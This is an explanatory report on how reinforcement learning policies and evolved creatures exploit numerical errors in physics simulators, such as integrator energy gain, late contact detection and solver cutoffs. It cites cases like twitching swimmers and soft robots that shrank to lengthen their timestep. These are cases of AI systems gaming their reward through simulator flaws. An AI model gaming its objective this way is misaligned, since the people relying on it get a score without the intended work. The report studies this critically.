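# How reinforcement learning exploits numerical errors in simulated training environments

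## What does a physics simulator compute in one step, and where do errors enter?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high scores become more frequent. Roboticists use this method to teach machines to walk, balance and grasp, and they do most of the training in a physics simulator, which is software that predicts how bodies move under gravity, motor forces and contact. A simulator only approximates the laws of motion. It advances time in small steps, stops solving its equations once the answer is close enough, and stores every quantity with a limited number of digits. Each of these shortcuts introduces an error, usually too small for a viewer to notice. Trial and error can find motions that score well because of such an error, such as a gait that gains speed when the simulator pushes a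 foot back out of the floor. The resulting controller may work only in that simulator.

Training on the physical robot would avoid simulation errors, but it is impractical for most laboratories. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk stably. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, wear down parts, and require someone to reset the robot after each fall.

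### The training loop

The policy is the part that learns. It is a rule (in practice a neural network) that maps observations to actions. At regular intervals it receives an observation, such as joint angles and the tilt of the body, and outputs an action, such as a target angle for every joint. The simulator then moves the world forward, and a reward function written by the designer scores the result. This repeats until the robot falls or time runs out, which ends the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average return. Whether a motion is physically possible affects training only through the simulator and the reward function.

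The control step is the interval between two consecutive actions of the policy. The physics step is the much shorter interval by which the engine advances the simulated world, and its length is the timestep, h. In its *legged robot config*, LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework for legged robots, has a default control step of 20 ms and divides it into four physics steps of 5 ms each. The MuJoCo engine's default timestep is 2 ms. At the LeggedGym-Ex settings, a 20-second episode contains 1,000 actions and 4,000 physics steps, so a policy that finds an error that increases its reward in one physics step has thousands of chances to repeat it.

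### One physics step, with a foot landing

A robot's foot that drops freely for a tenth of a second falls 4.9 cm and hits a flat floor at just under 1 metre per second. In this example, the simulator uses a timestep of 5 ms.

A physics simulator usually repeats three steps: it detects collisions, computes contact forces, and integrates positions and velocities forward (Bender, Erleben and Trinkle, *Interactive Simulation of Rigid Body Dynamics in Computer Graphics*). The order varies slightly between engines. The code in MuJoCo's *Simulation* first handles everything that depends on position, including collision detection, then velocities, motor forces and constraint forces, and calls the integrator last. According to its *Numerical Methods Primer*, the DART engine advances velocities first, corrects them with contact impulses, and then moves the bodies.

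**Collision detection** finds which bodies touch. Testing every pair in full detail would take too much computation, since 100 bodies form 4,950 pairs. A broad phase therefore encloses each body in a simple shape, such as a sphere, and discards pairs whose shapes do not overlap. A narrow phase then checks the actual geometry of the remaining pairs and returns contact points.

The basic test checks for contact only at a single instant. Our foot moves almost 5 mm in one step. If it is 2 mm above the floor at one check, the engine detects no contact, and by the next check the foot is nearly 3 mm inside the floor. With a solid floor, the engine still detects the contact, but late. A small, fast part can pass completely through a thin plate between checks, so the engine never detects the contact. Continuous collision detection guards against this by sweeping a shape along its path between checks,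 but it takes more computing time. The sample settings for a contact-rich manipulation task in Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* leave it off.

The contacts that the engine does find can also be wrong. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference* (for version 3.2.0), the general collision routine returns a single contact point for two flat surfaces, which typically makes them slide or wobble. By default, MuJoCo also speeds up collision detection by replacing a detailed mesh with its convex hull, the shape that shrink-wrap would form around it. This fills in the arch of a foot, so the simulator registers contact with a pebble that would fit under the real arch without touching it.

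**Contact and joint forces.** Next the engine needs forces that stop the foot from sinking and hold the leg together at its joints. For contact the conditions are short. Write g for the gap between foot and floor and λ for the force with which the floor pushes:

g ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, g · λ = 0

Bodies may not overlap, and the floor can push but not pull, and only when the gap is zero. Friction adds a sideways force of at most μλ, where μ is the coefficient of friction and λ is the normal force. Contacts and joints also affect one another. For example, a force at the heel changes the load on the toe and the torque at the knee. In general, these constraints together have no closed-form solution, so a constraint solver starts with a guess and improves it iteratively until the remaining error drops below a tolerance or it reaches an iteration limit. MuJoCo's reference lists a limit of 100 iterations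 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, though its default solver usually needs only two or three iterations.

If the solver stops too early, the forces are wrong, and a simulated foot can sink slightly into the ground or slide where friction should have held it. The guide to MuJoCo Warp, a version of the MuJoCo engine for graphics processors, warns that cutting the iteration limits too far can make the simulation inaccurate or unstable.

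Many engines do not impose the contact conditions exactly in the first place. Andrews, Erleben and Ferguson (2022), in *Contact and Friction Simulation for Computer Graphics*, distinguish constraint-based methods of the kind above from penalty methods, which place a small imaginary spring between the bodies and need some overlap before the spring pushes back, and from impulse methods, which treat contact as a series of tiny collisions. They also show that a simulator working in finite steps turns forces into impulses:

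M · v(new) = M · v(old) + h · f

Here M is the mass, v the velocity and f the force. To bring a 1 kg foot from 1 m/s to rest in a single step, f must be 200 newtons at a timestep of 5 ms and 500 newtons at 2 ms. A reward function that penalizes hard landings in proportion to this force would therefore penalize the same landing two and a half times as much at 2 ms.

**Integration.** The engine now has an acceleration a and must work out where the foot goes. The common formula is semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to move the body:

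v(new) = v(old) + h · a
q(new) = q(old) + h · v(new)

Here q is the position. Both lines treat a quantity that changes throughout the step as if it were constant. In time t, the foot should fall ½gt², where g now stands for gravitational acceleration, but the formula gives ½gt² + ½gth. After a tenth of a second, the simulated foot has fallen too far by 8 mm at a timestep of one sixtieth of a second, 2.5 mm at 5 ms, and 1 mm at 2 ms. The error shrinks in proportion to h. In other motions, such as fast spinning, integration errors can add energy to a body, which a learned policy might exploit.

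**Position correction.** The foot is now slightly inside the floor, because of the late contact, the unfinished solve or the integrator. Uncorrected, such errors would accumulate until the robot sank through the floor. Engines therefore add a correction that pushes overlapping bodies apart, which Andrews and colleagues call constraint stabilization. MuJoCo uses a virtual spring and damper inside the contact constraint. If the correction changes the foot's velocity, the foot may leave the floor with speed that no motor supplied.

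### Rounding and overflow

All of this arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the computer's form of scientific notation, which have a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent. A 32-bit number has about 7 decimal digits and a maximum of roughly 3 × 10³⁸. A 64-bit number has about 16 digits and a maximum of roughly 10³⁰⁸. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. For 32-bit coordinates in metres, the gap is about 0.0001 mm at 1 m from the origin, 0.001 mm at 10 m, and 0.06 mm at 1 km. A foot 1 km from the origin, moving at 5 mm per second, should advance 0.025 mm in a 5 ms step. That is less than half the gap, so the sum rounds back to the old position and the foot never moves. A user of NVIDIA's Isaac Sim describes the same effect at a smaller scale in *PhysX float32 precision limit*, a forum post about a rigid body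 that freezes when asked to move less than about a micrometre.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may add them in a different order each time. MuJoCo Warp is therefore not deterministic on graphics processors, and two runs of the same code can differ slightly. In many mechanical systems, such small differences grow exponentially.

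Overflow happens when a number exceeds the largest value its format can hold. The result is an infinity, and further arithmetic can turn that into "not a number", a marker that spreads to later calculations that use it. MuJoCo checks for invalid or very large values at each step and resets the simulation when it finds them. Overflow can also mean that a program has run out of reserved memory. MuJoCo Warp reserves a fixed amount of space for contacts and constraints, and exceeding it causes what the documentation calls undefined behavior. The engine prints a warning by default, but printing slows large training runs and users can turn it off.

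### One odd gait, three possible causes

Suppose a policy is trained to make a robot walk, but the robot instead glides forward with both feet on the ground and its legs quivering. This could look like a simulator bug without being one.

The sliding could be a numerical artifact, meaning behaviour that comes from how the engine computes the equations rather than from the equations themselves. In that case, the equations include enough friction to hold the feet in place, but the solver reaches its iteration limit before the friction forces reach their proper values, so the feet slip forward a little with every quiver. With more solver iterations or a shorter timestep, the feet would stick.

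A modelling error occurs when the engine accurately solves the wrong equations. If a designer enters a friction coefficient of 0.1 for a rubber sole on concrete, the engine correctly simulates a robot on something close to ice, and better arithmetic won't fix the error. Another standard example is a simulated motor that delivers any torque instantly, whereas a real motor has limits and delays. In explaining why simulators deviate from reality, Bao and colleagues distinguish faulty models of motors, terrain and sensors from numerical artifacts caused by discretization, integration schemes and contact solvers.

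The problem could also be the reward. Suppose the real floor is slippery and the simulator models it correctly, but the designer wanted the robot to take steps and rewarded only forward speed. Gliding is then a good way to earn the reward, and it might well work on the real robot.

Numerical artifacts and modelling errors need entirely different remedies, so it matters which one is present, but the distinction is not always clear. In MuJoCo, the designer chooses a time constant for the contact spring, and a safety rule, on by default, raises it to twice the timestep if the chosen value is smaller. A contact set to 5 ms therefore runs at 10 ms when the timestep is 5 ms, but at the intended 5 ms when the timestep is 2 ms. Reducing the timestep in such a model can thus change the contact being modelled as well as the numerical error in simulating it.

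In this report, a policy exploits a numerical artifact when its return depends on the artifact and falls when the artifact is removed. This definition does not require intent. If the gliding robot earns a return of 1,000 with a loose solver tolerance and 300 with a tight one, with the policy and everything else unchanged, the drop suggests that most of its return depended on the solver stopping before it converged. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because a policy tuned closely to one set of dynamics can do worse under slightly different dynamics even if it never gained from an error.

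### Why engines accept the errors

Simulators could be far more accurate, but accuracy takes computing time. Much of the technology comes from computer games, where a reasonable target is 60 frames per second, and Bender and colleagues observe that such limits leave too little time to compute accurate solutions. Robot training doesn't have to keep up with a human viewer, but speed still matters because training takes so many steps. For example, 50 million interactions at four physics steps each make 200 million physics steps, and halving the timestep doubles that number. Researchers also repeat the whole run whenever they change the reward.

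Hardware has met part of this demand. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's current framework for robot learning, its predecessor Isaac Gym cut training from days to hours by running the physics on a graphics processor and passing the results directly to the learning code. The rest of the speed comes from reducing accuracy. MuJoCo's reference describes the timestep as the most important parameter in the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and advises that for optimization it "should be made as large as possible". Training a policy is an optimization, so following this advice means using the least accurate physics in the process most likely to find its errors.

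MuJoCo and NVIDIA's PhysX are both currently used for training. PhysX is the default engine in Isaac Lab 3.0, whose *Physics Backends* page also lists a beta option, Newton, a newer engine that uses MuJoCo Warp as its solver. Isaac Lab's default timestep is one sixtieth of a second, according to its *Source code for isaaclab.sim.simulation_cfg*.

| Engine | Default timestep | Number format |
|---|---|---|
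| MuJoCo | 2 ms | 64-bit |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2 ms, copied from the MuJoCo model | 32-bit |
| PhysX in Isaac Lab | 16.7 ms | 32-bit |
| Newton in Isaac Lab, with MuJoCo Warp | 16.7 ms | 32-bit |

At the default timestep of 16.7 ms, a foot landing at 1 m/s can be more than 1.5 cm inside the floor before the engine registers the contact. Individual tasks often override the defaults. The settings one user exported from Isaac Lab for a humanoid robot, posted in *RL Policy Deployment on Isaac Sim fails*, have a timestep of 5 ms and allow the solver to stop after a single position iteration. Defaults therefore give only a rough idea of the physics a particular policy was trained with, and identifying the errors it could have exploited requires the configuration file of the training run.

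## Why do optimizers find errors that ordinary use does not show?

An engineer who tests one controller in a simulator encounters only the simulator's error for that controller. The engineer chose the controller for reasons unrelated to the error, so the error is probably typical, which usually means small. Training compares a very large number of policies and keeps those with the highest simulated return. A policy's return can be high because the policy is good or because an error raises it, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the total return.

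### The selection argument

For any policy π:

simulated return(π) = true return(π) + error(π)

The true return is what the policy would earn if the simulator solved its equations exactly, though the argument also holds if it is defined as what the policy would earn on the real robot. The error depends on the policy, because a robot that stamps its feet produces different contact errors from one that shuffles. Maximizing the sum of true return and error therefore favours policies with large errors that raise their scores, as well as policies with high true returns. An error that was the same for every policy would not affect which one scores highest.

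Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true return of exactly 100. The simulator's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A candidate picked at random scores 100 on average, while the highest scorer averages about 132, although it is no better than the rest. An error of +30 or more occurs in about one candidate in 740, so an engineer who tests a single candidate will almost never see one, but a search through all 1,000 will find at least one about three times in four.

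With 10 candidates the winner's score is about 15 points too high, and with a million it is about 49 points too high. The error grows slowly because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution, but simulator errors may be distributed very differently. If 999 candidates have no error and one has a gait that triggers a bug worth 500 points, the average error is half a point. Tests on a handful of ordinary gaits will probably miss the bug, but a search that scores all 1,000 candidates will pick the one with the bug every time.

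Selection still favors better candidates when their true returns differ. If true returns also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the winner scores about 46 points above the average, and about half of that lead comes from a higher true return. That share shrinks when the candidates have nearly equal true returns. This may happen late in training, when the policy has already learned most of what it can from the task.

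Most training algorithms adjust one policy in small steps rather than drawing independent candidates. Neighbouring policies share much of their error, which weakens the effect in the example. But small steps can also gradually increase the reward gained from an error. If stamping slightly harder earns slightly more reward through a contact error, the next update makes the robot stamp harder still. Training can thus reach motions that random sampling would almost never produce.

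### Two theorems about choosing the maximum

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. They showed that the chosen option should be expected to disappoint even if every individual estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then:

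V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, they originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 because their simulation contained an error.

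The theorem treats errors as random, so a fresh estimate of the chosen option would expose the mistake. But a simulator's errors are mostly repeatable, so running the winning policy again in the same engine triggers the same error and reproduces the inflated score. The inequality still holds for repeatable errors because it does not depend on averaging. The winner's error is always at least as favourable as the error of the truly best policy. If the engine simulates the truly best policy accurately, any policy that beats it in simulation does so through a favourable error.

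Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought a related result into robotics. Their setting is a designer who doesn't know the robot's exact masses, friction or delays. The designer draws n sets of these parameters from a probability distribution, builds a simulator for each, and trains the policy that has the highest average return across them. Write J(θ, ξ) for the return of a policy with settings θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) for the average over the n simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

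E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where E is the average over random draws of the parameters and both maxima run over all policies. The first term is the score that the winning policy earns, on average, in the simulators that selected it. The second is the best average return that any policy could achieve over the whole distribution. On each particular draw, the winner scores at least as high as the policy that is best overall, so the first term cannot be smaller. This is a case of Jensen's inequality.

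Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected value of the first term never rises as n grows, so the bias cannot grow. They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus and must choose one spring setting that keeps the flight as low as possible. When they optimized the setting for 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.9 metres of height.

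The proof covers errors from sampling too few parameter sets, but a numerical artifact can be present in every sample. If all n simulators use the same timestep and it adds energy to a fast-moving leg, a policy can exploit this energy in each of them, and increasing n does not help. Muratore and colleagues write that any optimization method will automatically exploit a simulator's imperfections, but that claim goes beyond what they prove.

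### Which errors a policy can exploit

Karl Sims made a similar claim in 1994, after breeding virtual creatures from jointed blocks. He used artificial evolution, which copies and mutates the designs that score best. He warned that any bug that leaks energy into the simulation, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He added that this can help debug a physics program, though it is not necessarily the most practical method. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) recounts that some of his early swimming creatures gained speed from integration errors. Sims's project page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, links to a video of outtakes that show unexpected ways of cheating.

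Many errors are useless to a policy, so "inevitably" is too strong. A policy can exploit an error only if it can reach the error, trigger it repeatedly and control its effect, and if that effect increases the reward.

A policy can exploit only the errors it can reach during training. In 32-bit arithmetic, a slow foot can freeze in place 1 km from the origin. A robot that starts at the origin and walks at 2 m/s for a 20-second episode gets only 40 metres away, so its policy will never encounter this error, but any policy that puts a foot down can encounter late contact detection.

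An artifact has to occur often enough during training for the optimizer to connect it with the actions that caused it. A lucky bounce that depends on the exact starting position won't happen again if the next episode starts a millimetre to the left. Once per episode is enough if the artifact's effect is large. In an aircraft-landing simulation that Lehman and colleagues describe, an overflow in the force calculation gave a perfect score.

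**Control.** The error's effect must depend consistently on the policy's actions. An error that pushes the robot forward on one step and backward on the next is of little use to a policy that has to run forward.

An error is useful to the optimizer only if it raises the return. If the reward is forward speed, a foot that sinks 3 mm into the floor raises the return only if the engine's correction also moves the robot forward. An error can also raise the return indirectly. Many reward functions penalize motor effort, so an upward push from the engine raises the return if it lets the motors work less.

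In an experiment on video games, agents found bugs far more often when they were rewarded for finding them. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted bugs in two games and ran different agents for 1,000 episodes each. An agent that played at random rarely hit a bug. In the game with four bugs, an agent rewarded for finding them found all four in an average of 879 of its 1,000 episodes, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent did so in only 25.

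These conditions explain why random jitter is mostly harmless. Suppose that rounding moves a robot by 0.1 mm in every physics step, forward or backward with equal probability. Over the 4,000 steps of a 20-second episode, most of these movements cancel, and the robot typically ends up about 6 mm from where it should be. Over many episodes the average is zero whatever the policy does, so training cannot learn to exploit the error. If a contact correction instead pushes the robot forward by 0.1 mm at every step, the robot gains 40 cm per episode, and a policy can learn to land the robot's feet so that this happens every time.

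Some reward functions make jitter useful. For example, if the reward is based on the greatest height reached during an episode, upward kicks can increase it and downward kicks don't reduce it, so a policy gains by seeking out states where the jitter is large. Rounding is also not always random, since the frozen foot freezes every time.

### A measured case: the ANYmal D robot

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured the selection effect in a simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and motor commands. A policy trains on these predictions, each of which is fed back into the network to produce the next. The network has no contact solver or integrator, so its errors come instead from gaps in what it has learned.

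Singh rebuilt a published system of this kind, the Robotic World Model, and trained it on the data its developers had released, which are 10,000 rows covering 200 seconds of trotting. The robot never falls in the data, and a thigh touches the ground in only one row. Singh then trained policies inside three of the rebuilt networks and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot, built by hand in MuJoCo. To check that model, Singh first ran the developers' own policy in it, and the robot fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

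The rebuilt networks predicted held-out recordings accurately. The three policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the networks, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. When Singh gave the networks the true history leading up to real falls, they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

Two further measurements suggest that training steered the policies into the region where the networks were wrong. The failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. A policy trained in the developers' released network fell in only 10% of episodes, and its ratio was 1.9. The failed policies also had higher imagined returns, at 3.79 to 5.13, against 2.07. The returns are weaker evidence because the released system subtracts an uncertainty penalty from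 the reward, and the rebuilt networks had no such penalty.

The audit also shows why ordinary checks missed the problem. Replaying recorded commands tests a simulator only in the states the recorded robot reached, and a policy in training reaches others. Singh later fine-tuned 18 copies of the released network on data from the physics model. At both one and eight steps ahead, all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original network did, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk.

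These results cover one robot and one gait on flat ground, and the final test was in another simulation, not on hardware. A conventional physics engine is also unlikely to be wrong in the same way, because it computes gravity and contact for any posture, so a badly balanced robot will normally fall. Errors that favour the robot probably occur in fewer situations in such an engine and are harder to reach.

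### How often does it happen?

Most of the evidence about physics engines is anecdotal, and people tend to report the surprising cases. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received more than 90 and published 32, which they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report having gathered around 60 examples of systems that satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose, including some that exploit simulator bugs. They call such behaviour common, but the number of examples doesn't show how common it is without the number of projects they were drawn from.

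The selection could also leave out cases. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually treat such exploits as a nuisance, fix the bug and publish nothing about it. They may not notice an exploit that adds 5% to the return of a normal-looking gait. Repeated discoveries within one project are harder to attribute to chance. The newer collection *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes a hide-and-seek game in the MuJoCo engine whose agents kept finding new ways to exploit the physics after the researchers had fixed an earlier one. This example is also selected, though, because the project is in the collection for its exploits.

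To estimate a base rate for policies that exploit numerical errors, researchers would need a set of training runs chosen before anyone had seen the results, such as every task in a benchmark, run with several algorithms and random seeds. They would then measure how far each trained policy's return falls when the suspected artifact is removed. Because a finely tuned policy may lose return after any small change to the simulation, they would also need a control, such as an equally small change to the robot's mass. The base rate would be the share of policies that lose clearly more than the control predicts.

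Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for numerical artifacts. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports reward hacking in 21.3% of 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, and in 16.2% of those from MuJoCo tasks. The largest categories of hacking it found are flaws in the objective, so these figures don't measure how many policies used an error in the physics. They also count episodes, and a single bad policy can produce many.

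Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, give more direct evidence about physics errors. They recorded every physics step while robot policies carried out benchmark tasks, and flagged objects that shot away from a contact faster than gravity or the robot could explain. For one policy, on five tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers, their counts imply that 59 of 260 episodes contained such an artifact. Most of these episodes failed, and they account for 40 of the policy's 44 failures on these tasks. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained an artifact. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way, so these figures measure how often a policy runs into an artifact by accident, not how often training turns one into a source of reward. They suggest that reach is easy to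 satisfy in some tasks and rarely satisfied in others.

Planting errors deliberately would give a clearer answer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this for language models by putting known loopholes into games and comparing how often a model wins with and without using them. Some loopholes clearly raised the win rate, while others were hard to turn into a win. A roboticist could add an energy leak of adjustable size to a simulator and count how many training runs learn to use it. This would show how large an error must be before training finds it, though not how often real physics engines contain errors of that size.

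## Can a policy gain energy from the timestep and the integrator?

An integrator can add energy to a moving part even when no motor does any work. With the simplest formula, the gain is slight for slow motion and enormous for fast motion, so a task that rewards speed can also reward rapid twitching. At least two artificial evolution projects have produced creatures that moved using energy created by a coarse simulation. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Experiments show that the timestep affects how trained policies move, but those discussed below do not show a policy getting its return from integration error.

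### Energy growth in a mass on a spring

Consider a mass on a frictionless spring. Once someone pulls it aside and lets go, it should swing back and forth forever with constant energy. If it completes f swings per second, its angular frequency is ω = 2πf, and its acceleration at position x is −ω²x. Explicit Euler, the simplest integrator, computes the new position and velocity from the old ones only:

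x(new) = x + h · v
v(new) = v − h · ω²x

Per kilogram of mass, the energy of motion plus the energy stored in the spring is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Inserting the new values gives

E(new) = ½(v − hω²x)² + ½ω²(x + hv)²

The first square contributes −hω²xv and the second contributes +hω²xv, so these terms cancel. The rest adds up to

E(new) = (1 + (hω)²) · E

The energy therefore grows by the same factor at every step, wherever the mass is in its swing. A graph of v against ωx shows why. The true motion follows a circle, but each explicit Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle and ends outside it, so the simulated motion spirals outward.

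At a timestep of 10 ms, the energy of a 0.5 Hz motion grows by 0.1% per step, or about 10% in a second. The energy of a 5 Hz motion grows by almost 10% per step, or about 12,000-fold in a second. Over a time t, energy grows by a factor of roughly exp(hω²t), where h is the timestep and ω is the angular frequency, so a motion ten times faster has an exponent about a hundred times larger. Shortening the timestep reduces the exponent only in proportion to h. The 5 Hz motion's energy still grows 130-fold in a second at 5 ms, and sevenfold at 2 ms.

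The effect is largest for light parts. A mass m on a spring of stiffness k has ω² = k/m, so halving the mass doubles the exponent.

Friction and drag can hide the error from an engineer who tests the simulator only with slow movements. Suppose drag removes energy at a rate c, as a fraction per second. Explicit Euler then multiplies the energy by about 1 − hc + (hω)² per step, so the motion grows only if hω² is larger than c. With c = 1 and a timestep of 10 ms, the 0.5 Hz motion dies down almost as it should, keeping 40% of its energy after a second instead of 37%. The energy of the 5 Hz motion grows about 5,000-fold in the same time.

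### How other integrators treat energy

With semi-implicit Euler, which moves the mass with the new velocity instead of the old one, the energy wavers within each swing but does not build up, because the quantity

½v² + ½ω²x² − ½hω²xv

stays exactly constant. As long as hω is below 2, this keeps the energy within a fixed band. For the 5 Hz motion at 10 ms, the top of the band is 37% above the bottom. Once hω exceeds 2, the energy grows without limit, and at hω = 2.1 it soon grows about 3.5-fold per step. The limit corresponds to a motion of 32 Hz at a timestep of 10 ms, and of 19 Hz at one sixtieth of a second. The bound also assumes a spring whose stiffness never changes. A policy alters the forces on a joint with every action, so the guarantee does not strictly cover a controlled robot.

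The classical Runge-Kutta method evaluates the forces four times per step and combines the results. It is much more accurate, and for this spring it loses very little energy. Implicit Euler uses the force and velocity at the end of the step, which the engine has to solve for. It is stable at any timestep, but each step divides the energy by the same factor by which explicit Euler multiplies it.

| Integrator | Energy factor per step | 5 Hz motion after one second at h = 10 ms |
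|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 + (hω)² | 12,000 times the energy |
| Semi-implicit Euler | No lasting growth while hω < 2 | Energy wavers within a fixed band |
| Runge-Kutta (fourth order) | About 1 − (hω)⁶/72 for small hω | 0.13% lost |
| Implicit Euler | 1 / (1 + (hω)²) | One 12,000th of the energy left |

MuJoCo's built-in integrator is semi-implicit Euler, which updates velocities before positions. *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020) used it with a timestep of 10 ms. DART also updates velocities first, so both engines avoid the steady energy growth of explicit Euler.

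Runge-Kutta can still produce a noticeable error if the timestep is long enough. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training tasks, uses it with a 200 ms timestep in Acrobot, where a policy swings up a two-link pendulum. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measured how far the pendulum's energy drifts when it should stay constant. The drift was 0.36% at 200 ms and about 850 times smaller at 50 ms. At 200 ms, the drift was large enough that the paper's energy check could not detect even a 30% error in the length of one link or the mass of the other. The paper does not show a policy benefiting from the drift.

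An integrator that removes energy would produce a different kind of exploit, because extra damping helps a policy that has to land, balance or hold an object still, but not one that has to run fast. With implicit Euler at 10 ms, a 5 Hz vibration loses half its energy every 74 ms without any work from the motors. A policy could therefore slam an arm into position and let the integrator stop the shaking. If the reward penalizes motor effort, the policy would also avoid the penalty for braking with the motors. The movement would look calm and precise, so a viewer would be much less likely to notice this exploit than a twitching swimmer. On a real arm with less damping, the shaking would continue.

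### Swimming creatures that twitched

Sims's swimming creatures are the best-known case of an exploit that depends on the integrator. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used a simple (presumably explicit) Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when body parts moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

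The spring calculation explains both features of this behaviour. Quick movements raise ω, and a given joint force shakes small parts faster because they have little mass. In the system that Sims later published, joints also had springs at the ends of their range, so a limb bouncing against its stops was a mass on a spring. The simulated water resisted every moving surface, so a limb with too much speed pushed too hard against it and drove the body forward. Swimming speed determined which creatures reproduced.

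The account gives no timestep, twitching frequency or swimming speed, so nobody can calculate from it how much energy the integrator supplied. It also does not describe retesting the same creature with a better integrator. The evidence that the creature exploited a numerical error is the diagnosis of the person who wrote the simulator and the close match between the behaviour and the integrator's known error.

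Sims's published system used a Runge-Kutta method that estimates its own error at each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. This removed the incentive to twitch, because the fast motions that had gained the most false energy were now simulated with the shortest steps. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims fixed this and other exploits, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics.

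### Soft robots that enlarged their own timestep

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots made of small deformable cells. Lehman and colleagues describe how these robots gained energy in a different way.

To save computation, the simulator gave each robot the longest timestep it estimated would be stable. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter timesteps than bodies with few cells. Evolution then reduced the bodies to only a few cells, which lengthened the timestep. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground between two steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force. This force added energy that no muscle had produced, and the robots vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

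In this account, the long timestep lets the cells sink too far, and a correction that grows with depth then pushes them out harder. The integrator does not need to create any energy for this to happen.

Evolution could find this exploit because the body's design controlled the accuracy of the physics. With a fixed timestep, a creature can only exploit motions that the integrator handles badly. Here, a smaller body made the physics less accurate for all of its motions. Each removed cell could lengthen the timestep slightly, so evolution could reach the exploit gradually.

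Cheney and colleagues made three changes:

- They increased the damping at contact with the ground, which takes energy out of each bounce.
- They raised the minimum size of a creature, so that evolution could no longer reach the smallest bodies and their long timesteps.
- They adjusted the timestep calculation so that cells sank less far into the ground.

Only the last change addresses the link between body size and accuracy. The extra damping may also slow down legitimate gaits, and the size limit rules out small robots that might have moved well without exploiting the numerical error. Lehman and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed.

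Letting an optimizer influence the timestep can work when the reward penalizes numerical error. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Time-Stepping in the Chaotic Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2025), a policy chooses the timestep for a simulation of three bodies that attract one another. The reward has one term for energy error and another for computing time, and it penalizes large errors more heavily early in the run because errors accumulate. A longer timestep saves computing time but reduces the reward if it makes the energy error too large. The soft robots faced no such penalty because their score depended on how they moved, not on whether the simulator conserved energy.

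### Physics steps and control steps

In most robot training, the body and the timestep are fixed, so a policy can't lengthen the timestep as the soft robots did. But designers often change the timestep, and the effect depends on which interval they change.

The number of physics steps per control step is called the decimation. *GS-Playground* (2026), a paper on a fast simulator for robot learning, notes that a lower decimation usually speeds up training but may make the physics less faithful. For example, lowering LeggedGym-Ex's decimation from its default of 4 to 1 would make each control step a single 20 ms physics step. The policy would still make the same number of decisions, so any difference in behaviour would come from the simulation.

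*GS-Playground* attributes its good results with longer physics steps to a stable solver, which it says preserves both physical fidelity and training convergence. Convergence is weak evidence of physical fidelity, because a policy that exploits an integration error can also converge, perhaps faster than one that doesn't. Testing a policy trained with the longer steps on a real robot would be more informative.

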